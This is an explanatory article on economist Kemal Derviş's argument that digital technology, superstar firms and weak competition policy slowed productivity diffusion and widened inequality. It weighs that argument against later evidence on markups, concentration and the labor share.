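# Kemal Derviş on technology, superstar firms and rising inequality

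## Who Kemal Derviş was and what he wrote about technology

Kemal Derviş (1949–2023) was a Turkish economist. He ran Turkey's economy ministry after the financial crisis of 2001, headed the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), and then moved to the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. From about 2015 he tried to explain why productivity (output per hour of work) was growing more slowly in most rich countries than it had a decade earlier, despite rapid improvements in digital technology, and why incomes inside those countries were becoming more unequal. With the economist Zia Qureshi and several others, he argued that a few very successful firms and a minority of highly skilled workers were collecting most of the gains, while governments did too little to spread them. Much of this work synthesized other economists' measurements of firms, wages and profits, and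 Derviş wrote few of the longer texts alone.

### Career

Derviş studied at the London School of Economics and received his doctorate from Princeton in 1973, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Kemal Dervis ’73*. He then taught at Princeton, where he helped pioneer general equilibrium modeling for development policy, his successor at Brookings recalled in *Climate, Global Governance, and Technology*, a volume of memorial essays by Ahmed, Bahar and colleagues (2023). A general equilibrium model solves for all the markets of an economy at once. In such a model, cutting the tariff on imported cloth makes clothes cheaper, lowers textile wages, moves some weavers to other industries, and slightly changes every household's income. The same calculation therefore covers both growth and distribution. Derviş later considered the two together when he wrote about digital technology, though he did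 so in prose rather than equations.

Derviş worked at the World Bank from the late 1970s until 2001, ending as vice president for poverty reduction and economic management, according to UNDP's obituary (2023). He returned to Turkey after financial crises in November 2000 and February 2001. Prime Minister Bülent Ecevit made him economy minister, and he ran the recovery program until he resigned in August 2002 after a quarrel inside the coalition, Daily Sabah reported. He led UNDP from 2005 to 2009 and the Global Economy and Development program at Brookings from April 2009 to November 2017. Homi Kharas, a colleague at Brookings, remembered him arguing that growth policies that left people out would lose democratic support and help populists and authoritarians, a concern that also recurs in his writing on technology.

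### The economic terms

*Economic rent* is income above what a firm or worker would need, under competition, to keep supplying the same thing. If a programmer would do her job for $90,000 but earns $150,000 because her employer has no serious rivals and shares some of its profit with staff, the extra $60,000 is rent.

A *markup* is price divided by marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. If a publisher charges $12 for a book that costs $10 to print, the markup is 1.2. The publisher also has to pay its editors out of the $2 difference, so a high markup is not necessarily rent. The gap between markup and rent can be very wide for software, because an extra copy costs almost nothing.

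*Market concentration* is the share of an industry's sales that its largest firms hold. If four supermarket chains take $60 of every $100 people spend on groceries, their combined share is 60 percent. The share would be the same whether the chains gained it by being better or by keeping others out.

The *labor share* is the part of national income, or of a firm's value added, that goes to workers. A bakery's value added is its sales minus the cost of the flour, power and other things it buys in. If its value added is $100,000 and it pays $60,000 in wages, its labor share is 60 percent. Derviş and Qureshi (2016) reported in *Income Distribution Within Countries* that workers across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, received about 67 percent of national income in the early 1990s and about six percentage points less by 2010. They were right to be cautious and call this a "correlate"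 of rising inequality, since a falling labor share makes incomes more unequal only because people who are already well off own most of the capital.

Inequality *between* countries and inequality *within* them can move in opposite directions. Suppose the world has two countries with two people each. In the poor country both earn $1,000, and in the rich one both earn $10,000, so all of the inequality is between countries. Then incomes in the poor country grow to $4,000 and $6,000, while in the rich country one person's income falls to $8,000 and the other's rises to $16,000. The rich country's average income is now 2.4 times the poor country's, down from ten times, but each country has become more unequal. Something similar happened in the real world over roughly the three decades to 2017. *Trends in Income Inequality* (Qureshi 2017) puts the net effect at a modest decline in global inequality,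 from a very high level.

*Market income* is what people receive from work and property before taxes and cash benefits, and *disposable income* is what they have afterward. Suppose one household earns $100,000 and another earns $20,000. If the government takes $20,000 in tax from the first household and gives it to the second, they end up with $80,000 and $40,000. The first household's income falls from five times the second's to twice the second's.

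Economists usually summarize such gaps with the *Gini coefficient*, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. The incomes of two people picked at random differ, on average, by twice the Gini times the mean income. In the figures Derviş and Qureshi used, the American Gini for disposable income rose from 0.34 in 1985 to 0.40 in 2013. If the mean income had been $50,000 in both years, the average gap between two random Americans would have grown from $34,000 to $40,000. In advanced economies the disposable Gini was about a third lower than the market one, but both had risen, so taxes and benefits had softened the trend without stopping it. Neither measure counts free schooling or health care, and Derviş and Qureshi warned that living conditions can differ a good deal between two countries with similar Ginis.

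### From a column on Uber to *Productive Equity*

Derviş had written about inequality for some years before technology became central to his work on the subject. In a November 2012 article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2012), he and the economist Uri Dadush noted that the real income of the poorest tenth of American households had grown by only 3.6 percent in three decades. In *How to stop the rise of income inequality* (2014), he discussed Thomas Piketty's account of capital accumulation.

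Derviş turned to digital firms in a July 2015 column, after French authorities arrested two Uber managers for ignoring an order to suspend the company's cheapest service. The World Economic Forum (2015) reprinted the column, *Is Uber a threat to democracy?*, as *The regulatory challenges of disruptive companies*. Derviş mostly sided with Uber, writing that it created more jobs than it destroyed and that the gains to the firm, its drivers and its customers far outweighed the losses. His practical complaints were that taxi drivers who had paid heavily for licenses had only days to adjust, that the app collected no value-added tax, and that Uber's drivers carried no passenger insurance. He also objected that the financial returns went overwhelmingly to the company's leadership, and that concentrated wealth could buy influence over regulators, media and elections. He ended by calling for a new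 social contract.

Six months later, on 12 January 2016, Derviş published a darker column, *Humanizing an inhuman future*, through Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion columns to newspapers. He was responding to *Humans Need Not Apply*, a book on AI and work by the computer scientist and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan. Much of the column is about digital markets and why competition does not quickly reduce the profits made in them.

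Derviş's answer was the business model. A firm borrows heavily, builds up large fixed costs and sells at a loss. Rivals cannot match its prices, so it grows almost unopposed until it is close to a monopoly. Then it raises prices and charges each customer the most that customer will pay, which economists call price discrimination. He followed Kaplan in using Amazon as the example. Its scale let it keep stock in many scattered places, which cut transport costs, and the savings paid for fast, free delivery that smaller sellers could not beat.

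The last step works only if something keeps rivals out after prices rise. Amazon's warehouses might do that, but Derviş named no equivalent for Uber. He also contradicted himself about Uber's customers. In July he wrote that they had shared in the gains, but in January he wrote that companies like Uber were taking "every penny" of the consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. The July claim is easier to believe, because a passenger who switches from a taxi to a cheaper Uber keeps some of the surplus.

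He thought these firms would have two consequences for everyone else. Mid-level jobs built on old skills would vanish faster than comparable new ones appeared. And if income shifted quickly toward the very rich, who save much of it, investment would fall short of savings and demand would weaken. He thought the disruption could affect some 20 percent of GDP and 40 percent of jobs by 2030, though "affect" is a very broad term.

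The rest of the column discusses what could replace the old social contract. Kaplan had suggested a "job mortgage", in which a company that expects to need a skill sponsors someone willing to learn it, and the student borrows against future pay. If no job follows, the student repays only a fraction and the company covers the rest. Derviş found this useful but much too small. He preferred an idea proposed in similar forms by France Stratégie, an advisory body to the French government, and the American entrepreneur Nick Hanauer. Every legal resident would accumulate claims over a lifetime, through residence, study, community service and earnings, and could use them for family leave, retraining or extra retirement income, regardless of employer. He also wanted competition policy strong enough to prevent global monopolies, and joint action against companies that shift profits to avoid tax. He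 hoped that the planned Pacific and Atlantic trade deals would help, but the United States left the Pacific deal a year later and the Atlantic one never came about.

Brookings and the Chumir Foundation for Ethics in Leadership, a non-profit, ran a research project that tested the kind of claims columns like these only assert. It studied what they called the "Great Paradox" of booming technology, stalled productivity and rising inequality. Qureshi, who had retired from the World Bank, recalled in the memorial volume by Ahmed and colleagues that when he arrived at Brookings, Derviş had just started the project and asked him to join it.

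Derviş and Qureshi first asked whether the paradox existed. American business productivity had grown by 3.2 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.4 percent a year in the following decade. Some economists blamed the statistics, since GDP largely leaves out free services such as internet search, and price indexes miss improvements in quality. In *The Productivity Slump*, Derviş and Qureshi (2016) cited two studies against that view. Chad Syverson had estimated the output lost to the slowdown at $2.7 trillion. The digital industries made up less than 8 percent of the economy, and for their unmeasured output to account for that loss, their true labor productivity would have had to rise by 363 percent in eleven years. David Byrne and colleagues had found that measurement errors mattered more before 2004 than after, so correcting them makes the slowdown look worse. Derviş and Qureshi concluded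 that most of the slowdown was real. They listed several possible causes, including a failure of *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from the firms or countries that first use it to the rest. The project later built much of its case on that failure.

The companion brief on income distribution, also from August 2016, documented the rise in inequality and left its causes to a later note. At the end of that month, the two men wrote about the productivity puzzle for newspaper readers in *Probing the Productivity Paradox*, published by Project Syndicate.

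Derviş and Laurence Chandy wrote the October 2016 essay *Are technology and globalization destined to drive up inequality?*. They described a complication that the Kaplan column had glossed over. Uber, Amazon and Airbnb may be near-monopolies, but they also make it easy for drivers, small sellers and people with rooms to rent to enter a market, which gives some unskilled people new ways to earn. Chandy and Derviş also discussed *predistribution*, meaning policies that change what people earn in markets, before taxes and transfers.

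In 2018 Derviş briefly sounded more optimistic. The economist Robert Gordon had argued that digital inventions, including AI, could not raise productivity as broadly as electricity and piped water had. In *Have we dodged the secular-stagnation bullet?*, Derviş (2018) wrote that this view looked too pessimistic now that growth was picking up around the world. He and Joel Bell, of the Chumir Foundation, were more cautious in the foreword to the project's final report, where they wrote that the pickup came mainly from more people working and that faster productivity growth had not yet appeared.

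That report came out in 2019 as a book, *Productive Equity*, by Bell, Derviş and colleagues. Its thesis is that the new technologies favored a few leading firms and workers with scarce skills, and that public policy was slow to spread the benefits. Bell and Derviş conceived the project and designed the research, which Qureshi led. They divided the writing as follows.

| Part of the book | Written by |
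|---|---|
| Foreword | Joel Bell and Kemal Derviş |
| Framework chapter | Joel Bell |
| Overview | Zia Qureshi and Kemal Derviş |
| Trends in growth, productivity and inequality | Karim Foda |
| Productivity gaps between firms | Dany Bahar |
| Why productivity growth slowed | Dany Bahar and Karim Foda |
| Technology and rising inequality | Zia Qureshi |
| National policy | Zia Qureshi |
| International cooperation | Kemal Derviş |

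Qureshi wrote the chapter that ties technology to inequality, and the only chapter Derviş wrote alone is about cooperation between governments. It is still fair to call the position "Derviş's argument", since he launched it, helped to frame it and defended it in public, as long as Qureshi, Bahar, Foda and Bell are also credited for the detailed case.

Very little of this work is about AI in particular. The Kaplan column starts from a book on AI, but the firms in it are retail and transport platforms. Chandy and Derviş included a short passage on AI, covering driverless vehicles and voice recognition, with estimates that automation threatened from 9 to 47 percent of jobs in OECD countries. In *Productive Equity*, Qureshi and Derviş listed AI with robotics as a sign of digital progress, and Bell raised the possibility that one or two countries might own it. In May 2019, Derviş (2019) called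 governing digital technology, a category much broader than AI, the biggest global challenge of the century.

Nearly all of his writing on technology also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Project Syndicate's archive has 122 of his columns, and the last, from August 2022, is about the war in Ukraine. Sebastian Strauss, a younger collaborator, drew on their last conversations for an essay that records Derviş's final views on AI, which concern catastrophe more than incomes.

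## How digital technology concentrates profits and pay, in Derviş's account

Derviş made his argument most fully in the overview chapter of *Productive Equity*, which he wrote with Qureshi in 2018. Most of their figures end a few years earlier.

### The productivity paradox

In the foreword to the book by Bell and colleagues, Bell and Derviş reported that annual productivity growth in advanced economies fell from just over 2 percent between 1990 and 2004 to about 1 percent between 2004 and 2016. The most tempting reason to doubt that slowdown is that GDP can miss the benefits of free digital services. Someone who used to buy a road atlas and now uses a free map on her phone is better off, but GDP is smaller by the price of the atlas.

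The 2016 brief by Derviş and Qureshi also cited estimates of what such services are worth to their users. Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow had produced the largest estimate based on putting a price on the time people spend online, and it equaled less than a third of the output lost to the American productivity slowdown. David Byrne and colleagues calculated that counting users' entire benefit would add about 0.3 percent a year to American GDP. Business productivity growth had slowed by 1.8 percentage points a year, six times as much.

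Differences in the slowdown across countries and industries also count against the objection. Chad Syverson found no relation between how much a country's productivity slowed and how much digital technology it makes or uses, although there should be one if unrecorded digital gains were the cause. Such gains should also have made the slowdown largest in services, where output is hard to measure, but in the United States it was, if anything, larger in manufacturing, trade and utilities. Derviş and Qureshi conceded that digital gains in health and education might be going unrecorded, but those gains would need to have grown enormously since 2004 to change the result.

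### Slow diffusion

If the productivity slowdown is real, it may be because the inventions are weaker than they look, as Robert Gordon argued. In response, Qureshi and Derviş cited OECD research by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal on *frontier firms*, the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry across 24 countries. Between 2001 and 2013, labor productivity rose by about 35 percent in frontier firms and by about 5 percent in the others. At those rates, a frontier firm that began twice as productive as a rival outside the frontier would have ended about 2.6 times as productive.

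If useful inventions had run out, the leading firms should have stalled too. Derviş and Qureshi (2016) had already concluded in *How To Solve The Productivity Paradox*, a reprint of their newspaper column, that the problem might be the slow spread of inventions.

Dany Bahar's chapter explains that weaker firms would be expected to grow faster and close the gap, because copying a method is cheaper than inventing one. He found that the least productive firms did grow fast, but those in the middle stalled while the top 1 percent pulled away, a pattern he called the "middle productivity trap". Productivity also grew more slowly in industries where the gaps between firms were wider.

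Bahar left the cause of the trap open. The gap is consistent with slow diffusion, but it would also appear if the newest methods benefited only very large firms. He also cited work by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on how technologies spread. The telegraph took an average of 45 years to reach the world's countries and the cell phone took five, but once newer technologies arrived, their use lagged further behind Western levels than that of older ones. Because this work compares countries, it is weak evidence about firms within the United States or Germany.

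### Why digital markets favor the leader

Qureshi and Derviş thought digital technology itself made it harder to catch up, because it creates *winner-takes-most markets*, in which the leading firm captures most of the sales or profit. The basic reason is that larger firms have lower costs per user. Suppose an online service costs $100 million a year to develop and run, however many people use it. That is $100 per user with 1 million users, but only $2 with 50 million. If the larger firm charges each user $10 a year, it makes an annual profit of $400 million, while a rival charging the same loses money until it has 10 million users.

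Serving one more customer costs a software firm almost nothing. Steelmakers also have scale economies, but each extra ton of steel takes ore and energy. Guellec (2021), in *Digital Innovation and the Distribution of Income*, traced this difference to the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A new idea for a car has to be built into each car, whereas software does not need a new physical product for each customer. Globalization also lets the software firm spread its fixed cost over customers in many countries.

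A *network effect* is the gain in a service's value to each user as more people use it. A new messaging app may work better than the old one but still be useless to someone whose friends all use the old one. Scale keeps the leader's costs low and network effects keep its customers from leaving, so the first firm to grow large has an advantage that a later firm may be unable to buy. Qureshi added that the internet makes prices and quality easy to compare, so even a small lead can attract a large share of customers.

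A firm with many users collects more data on what they want, which helps it improve its service and attract still more users. It may also learn what each user would pay. Suppose one customer would pay $10 for a download and another would pay $6. If the firm must set one price, it does best at $6 and takes in $12. If it can charge them separately, it takes in $16 and leaves neither customer with any surplus. Personalized pricing makes a market more profitable once a firm has won it, but does not win the market. Qureshi and Derviş wrote only that firms "may" be able to price this way, and did not estimate how often they did.

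Whether customers gain from a *superstar firm*, one far ahead of its rivals in productivity, sales and profits, depends partly on how much cheaper its technology is. Korinek and Ng (2017) modeled this in *The Macroeconomics of Superstars*, using online travel agencies as one example. Suppose ordinary travel agents charge $20 to book a trip, which just covers their costs, and a website can do it at a cost of $15. If a 1 percent price rise always reduces the website's sales by 2 percent, its most profitable price would be double its cost, or $30. The agents would undercut that, so the website charges just under $20 and keeps nearly all the saving. If the website's cost is only $5, its most profitable price is $10, so customers pay half what the agents charge and book four times as many trips. Derviş's conflicting claims about Uber's customers could each be true of a different firm.

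Guellec also described a force that works against concentration. Writing software takes far less capital than running a pharmaceutical laboratory, so newcomers can enter cheaply and take a whole market from the incumbent with a slightly better product. He judged that the forces favoring concentration had nevertheless been stronger, because incumbents could block rivals' access to data, promote technical standards that made switching harder, and buy promising start-ups.

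### Where competition policy failed

Whether incumbents can do those things depends partly on law. Qureshi and Derviş listed policy failures before technology when they explained why competition had weakened. They blamed a patent system that slowed the spread of inventions, lax antitrust enforcement, a wave of mergers, and regulations that kept new firms out.

A patent rewards invention by letting the inventor charge more for a while. It also exposes copiers to lawsuits, which small firms can least afford. Bell noted that American patent suits rose at least eightfold between 2003 and 2011. Many came from "patent trolls", companies that exist mainly to sue others over patents, and Bahar and Karim Foda cited evidence that firms cut research spending after such a suit. Trolls also sue large companies, so the lawsuits are better evidence that the system is expensive than that it protects leading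 firms.

Merger activity in OECD countries had more than doubled since the 1990s, which Qureshi and Derviş linked to more permissive antitrust policy. Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. Buying a start-up before it earns much barely changes market shares at first, but it may remove the firm most likely to challenge the buyer later.

The book's best example of how competition can raise productivity is iron ore mining. For about a century, high transport costs protected Minnesota's mines from foreign producers. In the early 1980s, Brazilian ore began to reach American steelmakers at lower prices, and within five years American producers had doubled their productivity, mostly by dropping old work rules that had led to overstaffing and idle machinery. They needed no new invention, which supports the claim that firms may leave good methods unused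 until a rival forces them to change.

Qureshi and Derviş found signs that competitive pressure was fading in the United States. The four largest firms' share of industry sales rose between 1982 and 2012 in every major sector they examined, by 10 to 15 percentage points in retail and finance and by 5 to 10 points elsewhere. The share of firms no more than five years old fell from about half to about a third, and average markups rose. Net business investment dropped from over 50 percent of net operating surplus, a measure of profit, in the early 1980s to under 25 percent in the early 2010s. This drop connects weak competition to the slow diffusion of technology, because new technology often comes built into new equipment. The financial crisis also depressed investment, but the decline started long before it.

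### From profits to the labor share

Profits were becoming concentrated in relatively few firms. Jason Furman and Peter Orszag compared returns on invested capital at American listed companies outside finance. In 2014, the company at the 90th percentile earned a return of about 100 percent, more than five times the median. About 25 years earlier, the 90th-percentile return had been about twice the median. The calculation excludes goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its net assets, so it overstates what shareholders earned at companies that reached the top by buying others. Guellec thought risk explained part of the gap, since investors want higher average returns in markets where they can lose everything.

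To show how much of the whole economy's income is rent, Qureshi and Derviş cited Gauti Eggertsson and colleagues, who estimated that "pure profits" rose from 3 percent of American income in 1985 to 17 percent in 2015. Pure profit is what remains after a firm has paid its workers and given its investors the return they could expect under competition. A firm with value added of $100, wages of $60 and capital of $250 makes a pure profit of $15 if investors require a 10 percent return ($25), but only $10 if they require 12 percent ($30). Nobody observes the required return directly, so the 17 percent estimate is much less certain than a figure for wages. Korinek and Ng cited a separate estimate by Simcha Barkai, who found a rise of 14 percentage points between 1984 and 2014. The two results agree closely, but both depend on an estimate of the required return.

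These profits widen inequality because so few people own the firms. In 2013 the wealthiest 1 percent of Americans held half of all stocks and mutual funds, and the top 10 percent held more than 90 percent.

Growth at superstar firms can also shrink the labor share without any firm cutting wages. Qureshi and Derviş took this part of the argument from Autor, Dorn and colleagues, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. The arithmetic is a weighted average:

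S = ω₁S₁ + ω₂S₂ + … + ωₙSₙ

S is the labor share of the whole economy, S₁ is the labor share of the first firm, and ω₁ is that firm's portion of total value added. Suppose the economy has two firms, a superstar that pays 40 percent of its value added to workers and an ordinary rival that pays 70 percent. If the superstar produces 20 percent of total value added, the economy's labor share is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 70 = 64 percent. If it grows to 50 percent of the total, the labor share falls to 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 70 = 55 percent. Each firm still pays workers the same portion of its value added, and the unweighted average of the two firms' labor shares stays at 55 percent.

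Superstar firms tend to have low labor shares because they can charge higher markups, and because a company that has already written its software needs few extra engineers when sales double. *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share* (2017), a shorter companion paper by the same economists, describes such firms gaining market share under "winner take most" competition.

Autor and colleagues tested the idea on American census records of firms going back to 1982. If it is right, the labor share should fall most in the industries where concentration rises most, and the fall should come mainly from shifts between firms. They found both patterns and similar ones outside the United States.

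In the example, the labor share falls from 64 to 55 percent, close to the actual American decline from the mid-60s around 2000 to the mid-50s around 2015. But the example's superstar firm gained 30 points of value added, while the four largest firms in real industries typically gained 5 to 15 points of sales over three decades. With the same labor shares, a 10-point shift would lower the overall labor share by only 3 points. This comparison is rough, because sales and value added are different measures and a superstar firm need not be among the top four, but it suggests that reallocation alone does not explain the whole decline. Qureshi's chapter lists several other causes, including automation, offshoring and weaker unions.

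### Pay, skills and employers' power

Workers at the leading firms did better than others. Jae Song and colleagues found that most of the rise in American wage inequality since the early 1980s came from growing differences in average pay between firms, except at the very top, where pay gaps inside firms also mattered. Qureshi and Derviş gave three reasons for these differences. Successful firms shared some of their rents with staff, skilled workers increasingly clustered in the same companies, and firms outsourced low-paid work. When a bank moves its cleaners to a contractor, the cleaners no longer share in its profits.

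A wider gap in average pay between firms is poor evidence of rent sharing unless we also know who works where. Suppose two firms each employ an engineer on $100,000 and a clerk on $40,000, so average pay is $70,000 at both. If both engineers move to one firm and both clerks to the other, the averages become $100,000 and $40,000, though nobody's pay has changed.

Computers also took over much of the routine work in bookkeeping, clerical jobs and repetitive production. Between 1995 and 2015, the share of OECD employment in middle-skill jobs fell by about 9.5 percentage points. The share in high-skill jobs rose by about 7.5 points, and the share in low-skill jobs, such as personal care, rose by about 2.

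Demand for advanced skills grew just as growth in their supply slowed. Americans born between 1875 and 1950 completed on average 0.4 more years of education than those born five years earlier, but the gain halved for later generations. As a result, the *skill premium*, the extra pay for more education or scarcer skills, rose. An American with a postgraduate degree could expect to earn 1.55 times as much as a high school graduate in 1980 and 2.15 times as much in 2016. Scarce skills also slow the spread of new technology, since a firm that cannot hire people who understand a new system has little reason to buy it.

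I would not put much of this rise down to superstar firms, though, because the premium rose especially fast between 1980 and 2000, before Facebook existed and before the period in which the OECD researchers measured the gap between frontier firms and the rest. The race between education and technology looks like a partly separate cause of inequality, and the later growth of superstar firms may have made that inequality worse.

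Qureshi and Derviş also argued that large employers had gained more power to hold down wages, which economists call monopsony power. They cited research finding that wages were lower where fewer employers competed for workers, and that employers on online job platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk competed very little with each other. Unions had weakened, and about a fifth to a quarter of American workers had signed agreements not to join a competitor.

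A firm can pay more than its rivals and still pay its workers less than their productivity would earn them in a competitive market. In the OECD data, wages at frontier firms rose faster than wages elsewhere but more slowly than the frontier firms' own productivity.

### Taxes and transfers

Governments could have offset more of the widening gap in market incomes, as they had earlier. In advanced economies, taxes and transfers offset about 60 percent of the increase in market inequality between 1985 and 1995, but hardly any of the increase from 1995 to 2010. If the Gini coefficient for market income rises by 0.05, the Gini for disposable income rises by 0.02 at the earlier rate of offset and by almost 0.05 at the later one. Existing redistribution still lowered the Gini by about a third, but it had largely stopped offsetting new increases in inequality.

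Qureshi and Derviş argued that lower taxes on high incomes and capital contributed to rising inequality, along with tighter social spending as governments tried to control their debts. The average top rate of income tax in OECD countries fell from 62 percent in 1981 to 35 percent in 2015. Corporate tax rates in advanced economies fell from about 45 percent in 1990 to 26 percent in 2015, as countries competed for companies that could move their profits abroad. Eggertsson estimated that a growing share of corporate profits was rent during the same decades that governments were cutting taxes on them.

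## Rival explanations and the evidence since

### Efficiency or market power

Derviş and Qureshi treated much of the leading firms' profit as rent. Other economists attributed those firms' success to better software, better management and lower costs. The difference matters for inequality because a firm that wins by cutting prices benefits its customers as well as its owners.

Autor and colleagues, who supplied the book's account of the falling labor share, thought tougher competition could be the cause. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, one for $30 and the other for $33, and each serves people nearby. Once customers can compare prices online, nearly all buy the $30 kettle. The market becomes far more concentrated simply because customers can shop around.

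Joe Kennedy defended superstar firms along these lines in *Monopoly Myths*, a 2021 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. He relied on two findings by Autor and colleagues. Productivity and patenting grew faster in industries that became more concentrated, and margins rose mainly at the firms that grew most, while the average firm's margin stayed fairly flat. Kennedy reasoned that if competition had weakened across an industry, small firms would have been able to raise their prices too. This is a good argument against a general weakening of competition, but a weaker one against the possibility that leading firms shut out their rivals, because the excluded rivals would also earn thin margins.

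Kennedy also cited OECD researchers who studied nine countries from 2002 to 2014. On average, the eight largest business groups' share of an industry's sales rose from 39 to 44 percent, and it rose more in industries where firms invested heavily in intangible assets such as software and patents. The researchers thought this concentration was mostly benign. But patents can also keep competitors out, as Qureshi and Derviş had argued, so the OECD result is consistent with both views.

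Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon found that domestic competition in the United States had declined and that industry leaders had responded by investing less, especially in intangible assets. This is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's account, in which superstar firms win because they invest more. Gutiérrez and Philippon blamed weaker antitrust enforcement, and argued that European markets had become more competitive than American ones under stricter regulators. Kennedy replied that Autor and colleagues had found similar patterns in countries with very different approaches to antitrust.

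In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) argued that market power explained both the growth of the largest firms and the fall in the labor share, without denying that those firms were more productive. In a companion paper with Simon Mongey, De Loecker and Eeckhout modeled technology and market structure together and found that both had contributed to market power. Large firms produced more efficiently, but they also charged customers more and depressed wages, and the net effect in the model was a loss.

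Derviş and Qureshi drew on both camps. Their overview chapter in *Productive Equity* (Brookings, 2019) cites Autor and colleagues on concentration and Gutiérrez and Philippon on weak investment, and treats both as evidence that competition had weakened. Both accounts can be true of the same firm at different times. A retailer may grow because its warehouses are better, then keep its lead by buying the start-ups that could have challenged it.

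Studies of single industries over long periods are the best way to tell these stages apart, since researchers can follow actual prices and costs. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, reviewed such studies and concluded that technology mattered a great deal. He found no sign in them that lax antitrust had increased market power. The antitrust scholars Baker and Scott Morton disagreed, citing several kinds of evidence, each with different weaknesses, that all showed market power growing for decades. Miller's evidence is stronger on causes, but it covers only the industries that researchers have studied closely.

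Economists can test whether a leading firm grows through efficiency or by excluding rivals by tracking its prices, adjusted for quality. Under efficiency, customers should pay less and buy more, whereas under exclusion, prices should rise or improvements should slow after rivals leave. The test is harder to apply to a free search engine, because the price stays at zero and economists would have to measure its quality or what advertisers pay.

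### How far markups rose

Qureshi and Derviş wrote that average markups at listed American firms had risen "by more than 350 percent" over about three decades. They took this from De Loecker and Eeckhout's 2017 working paper, which put the average price at 18 percent above marginal cost in 1980 and 67 percent above it at the end of the period. Since 67 is about 3.7 times 18, the markup rose by about 270 percent, to about 370 percent of its old level. Even the corrected figure sounds more dramatic than it is, because the ratio of price to marginal cost rose by 42 percent. A product with a marginal cost of $100 would have sold for $118 at the start and $167 at the end.

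The published version has a smaller rise, from 21 to 61 percent above cost between 1980 and 2016. Company accounts do not record marginal cost, so De Loecker and colleagues inferred the markup from a formula:

markup = θ × sales ÷ cost of goods sold

Cost of goods sold covers spending on inputs such as materials and production workers. θ is the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1 percent more of those inputs. If θ is 0.85, a firm that sells at marginal cost spends 85 percent of its sales revenue on them. A firm that spends only 70 percent has a markup of 0.85 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.21.

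The obvious objection is that a shift toward overhead can raise measured markups without raising profits. A retailer that replaces shop assistants with a website, for example, may move spending out of cost of goods sold. De Loecker and colleagues found that overhead did grow, from 15 to 21 percent of total costs, but the average profit rate also rose, from about 1 percent of sales to about 8 percent. They concluded that overhead explained only part of the increase in markups.

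Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment that reuses the original title, *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found a more damaging problem. The code behind the 2020 results had dropped 27 percent of the observations, mostly because companies had not reported overhead separately, and the article did not disclose this. Ford, Delta and UPS are among the companies that reported overhead inconsistently. The dropped observations tended to have lower markups, and this tendency grew over time.

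When Benkard and colleagues restored them, the average markup reached about the same level in 2016, but finance and insurance accounted for almost all of the rise. The method is unreliable for those firms because their sales include the interest they receive, while their costs usually leave out the interest they pay. It gives the mortgage company Fannie Mae a markup of 267 percent in 2011 and 2,130 percent in 2016.

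| Estimate for listed American firms | Starting markup | Final markup | Rise in margin above cost | Rise in price-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 working paper, from 1980 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 272% | 42% |
| 2020 published paper, 1980 to 2016 | 1.21 | 1.61 | 190% | 33% |
| 2026 re-estimate without finance, mid-1980s to 2016 | just under 1.30 | about 1.35 | about 17% | about 4% |

De Loecker and colleagues replied that the new result was caused by a few small drug companies that had costs but almost no sales. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry, and the result barely changed. Even when they dropped only those few companies, they found about half of the original increase. The 2020 estimate now looks too high, but by how much depends on which firms belong in the sample.

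The labor share provides a rough check on these estimates. If nothing else changes, it is inversely proportional to the markup. The 2020 estimate, a rise in the markup from 1.21 to 1.61, would therefore cut a labor share of 65 percent to 49 percent, while the 2026 estimate, a rise from 1.30 to 1.35, would cut it only to about 63 percent. The actual American share was in the mid-50s by 2015, so neither estimate fits unless automation or something else also affected the share.

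Benkard and colleagues confirmed only part of the 2020 paper's findings. They too found that sales moved toward firms with high markups and that the highest markups rose, though by about half as much. Within existing firms, however, markups fell on average. Derviş's picture of a few firms pulling away therefore holds up much better than the claim that American companies in general gained power over their customers.

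The rise in markups seems to have extended beyond America. In *Global Market Power and its Macroeconomic Implications*, Díez, Leigh and Tambunlertchai (2018) estimated that markups at listed firms in advanced economies had risen by an average of 39 percent since 1980, but they found less evidence of a rise in poorer economies. Their sample needs the same scrutiny. Fernald and Gandhi (2025) recommend checking markups inferred from accounts against estimates based on how customers actually respond to prices. If the two methods agreed across many industries, that would largely settle the argument over how much markups have risen.

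### National concentration and local choice

Some of the rise in national concentration has little to do with how many shops a customer can choose from. Suppose ten equal towns each have two bakeries that split the town's sales, so each bakery has 5 percent of the national market. A chain then opens in every town and takes a third of each town's sales. Each town now has three bakeries, but one company holds 33 percent of national sales.

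Kennedy reported that Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg found this pattern in American services, retail and wholesale trade between 1977 and 2013. Software let the best firms run many more branches cheaply, and local concentration fell as these firms expanded. The usual statistics for manufacturing have another flaw, which is that they leave out imports. ITIF's *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026) argues that concentration looks much lower once researchers include imports. De Loecker and colleagues also distrusted concentration figures, which depend heavily on how economists define a market.

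So the increases of 5 to 15 percentage points in *Productive Equity* are poor evidence that shoppers have fewer choices. They are better evidence about who owns the profits, since the chain's shareholders have replaced the bakery owners in ten towns. For an online service that covers the whole country, however, the national market is the relevant one.

### What counts as labor's share

Even the labor share, which seems simpler to measure than a markup, depends on which income statisticians count as pay. A self-employed plumber earns partly from her work and partly from her van and tools. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin calculated in 2013 that about a third of the decline in the official American labor share came from the way statisticians split such incomes.

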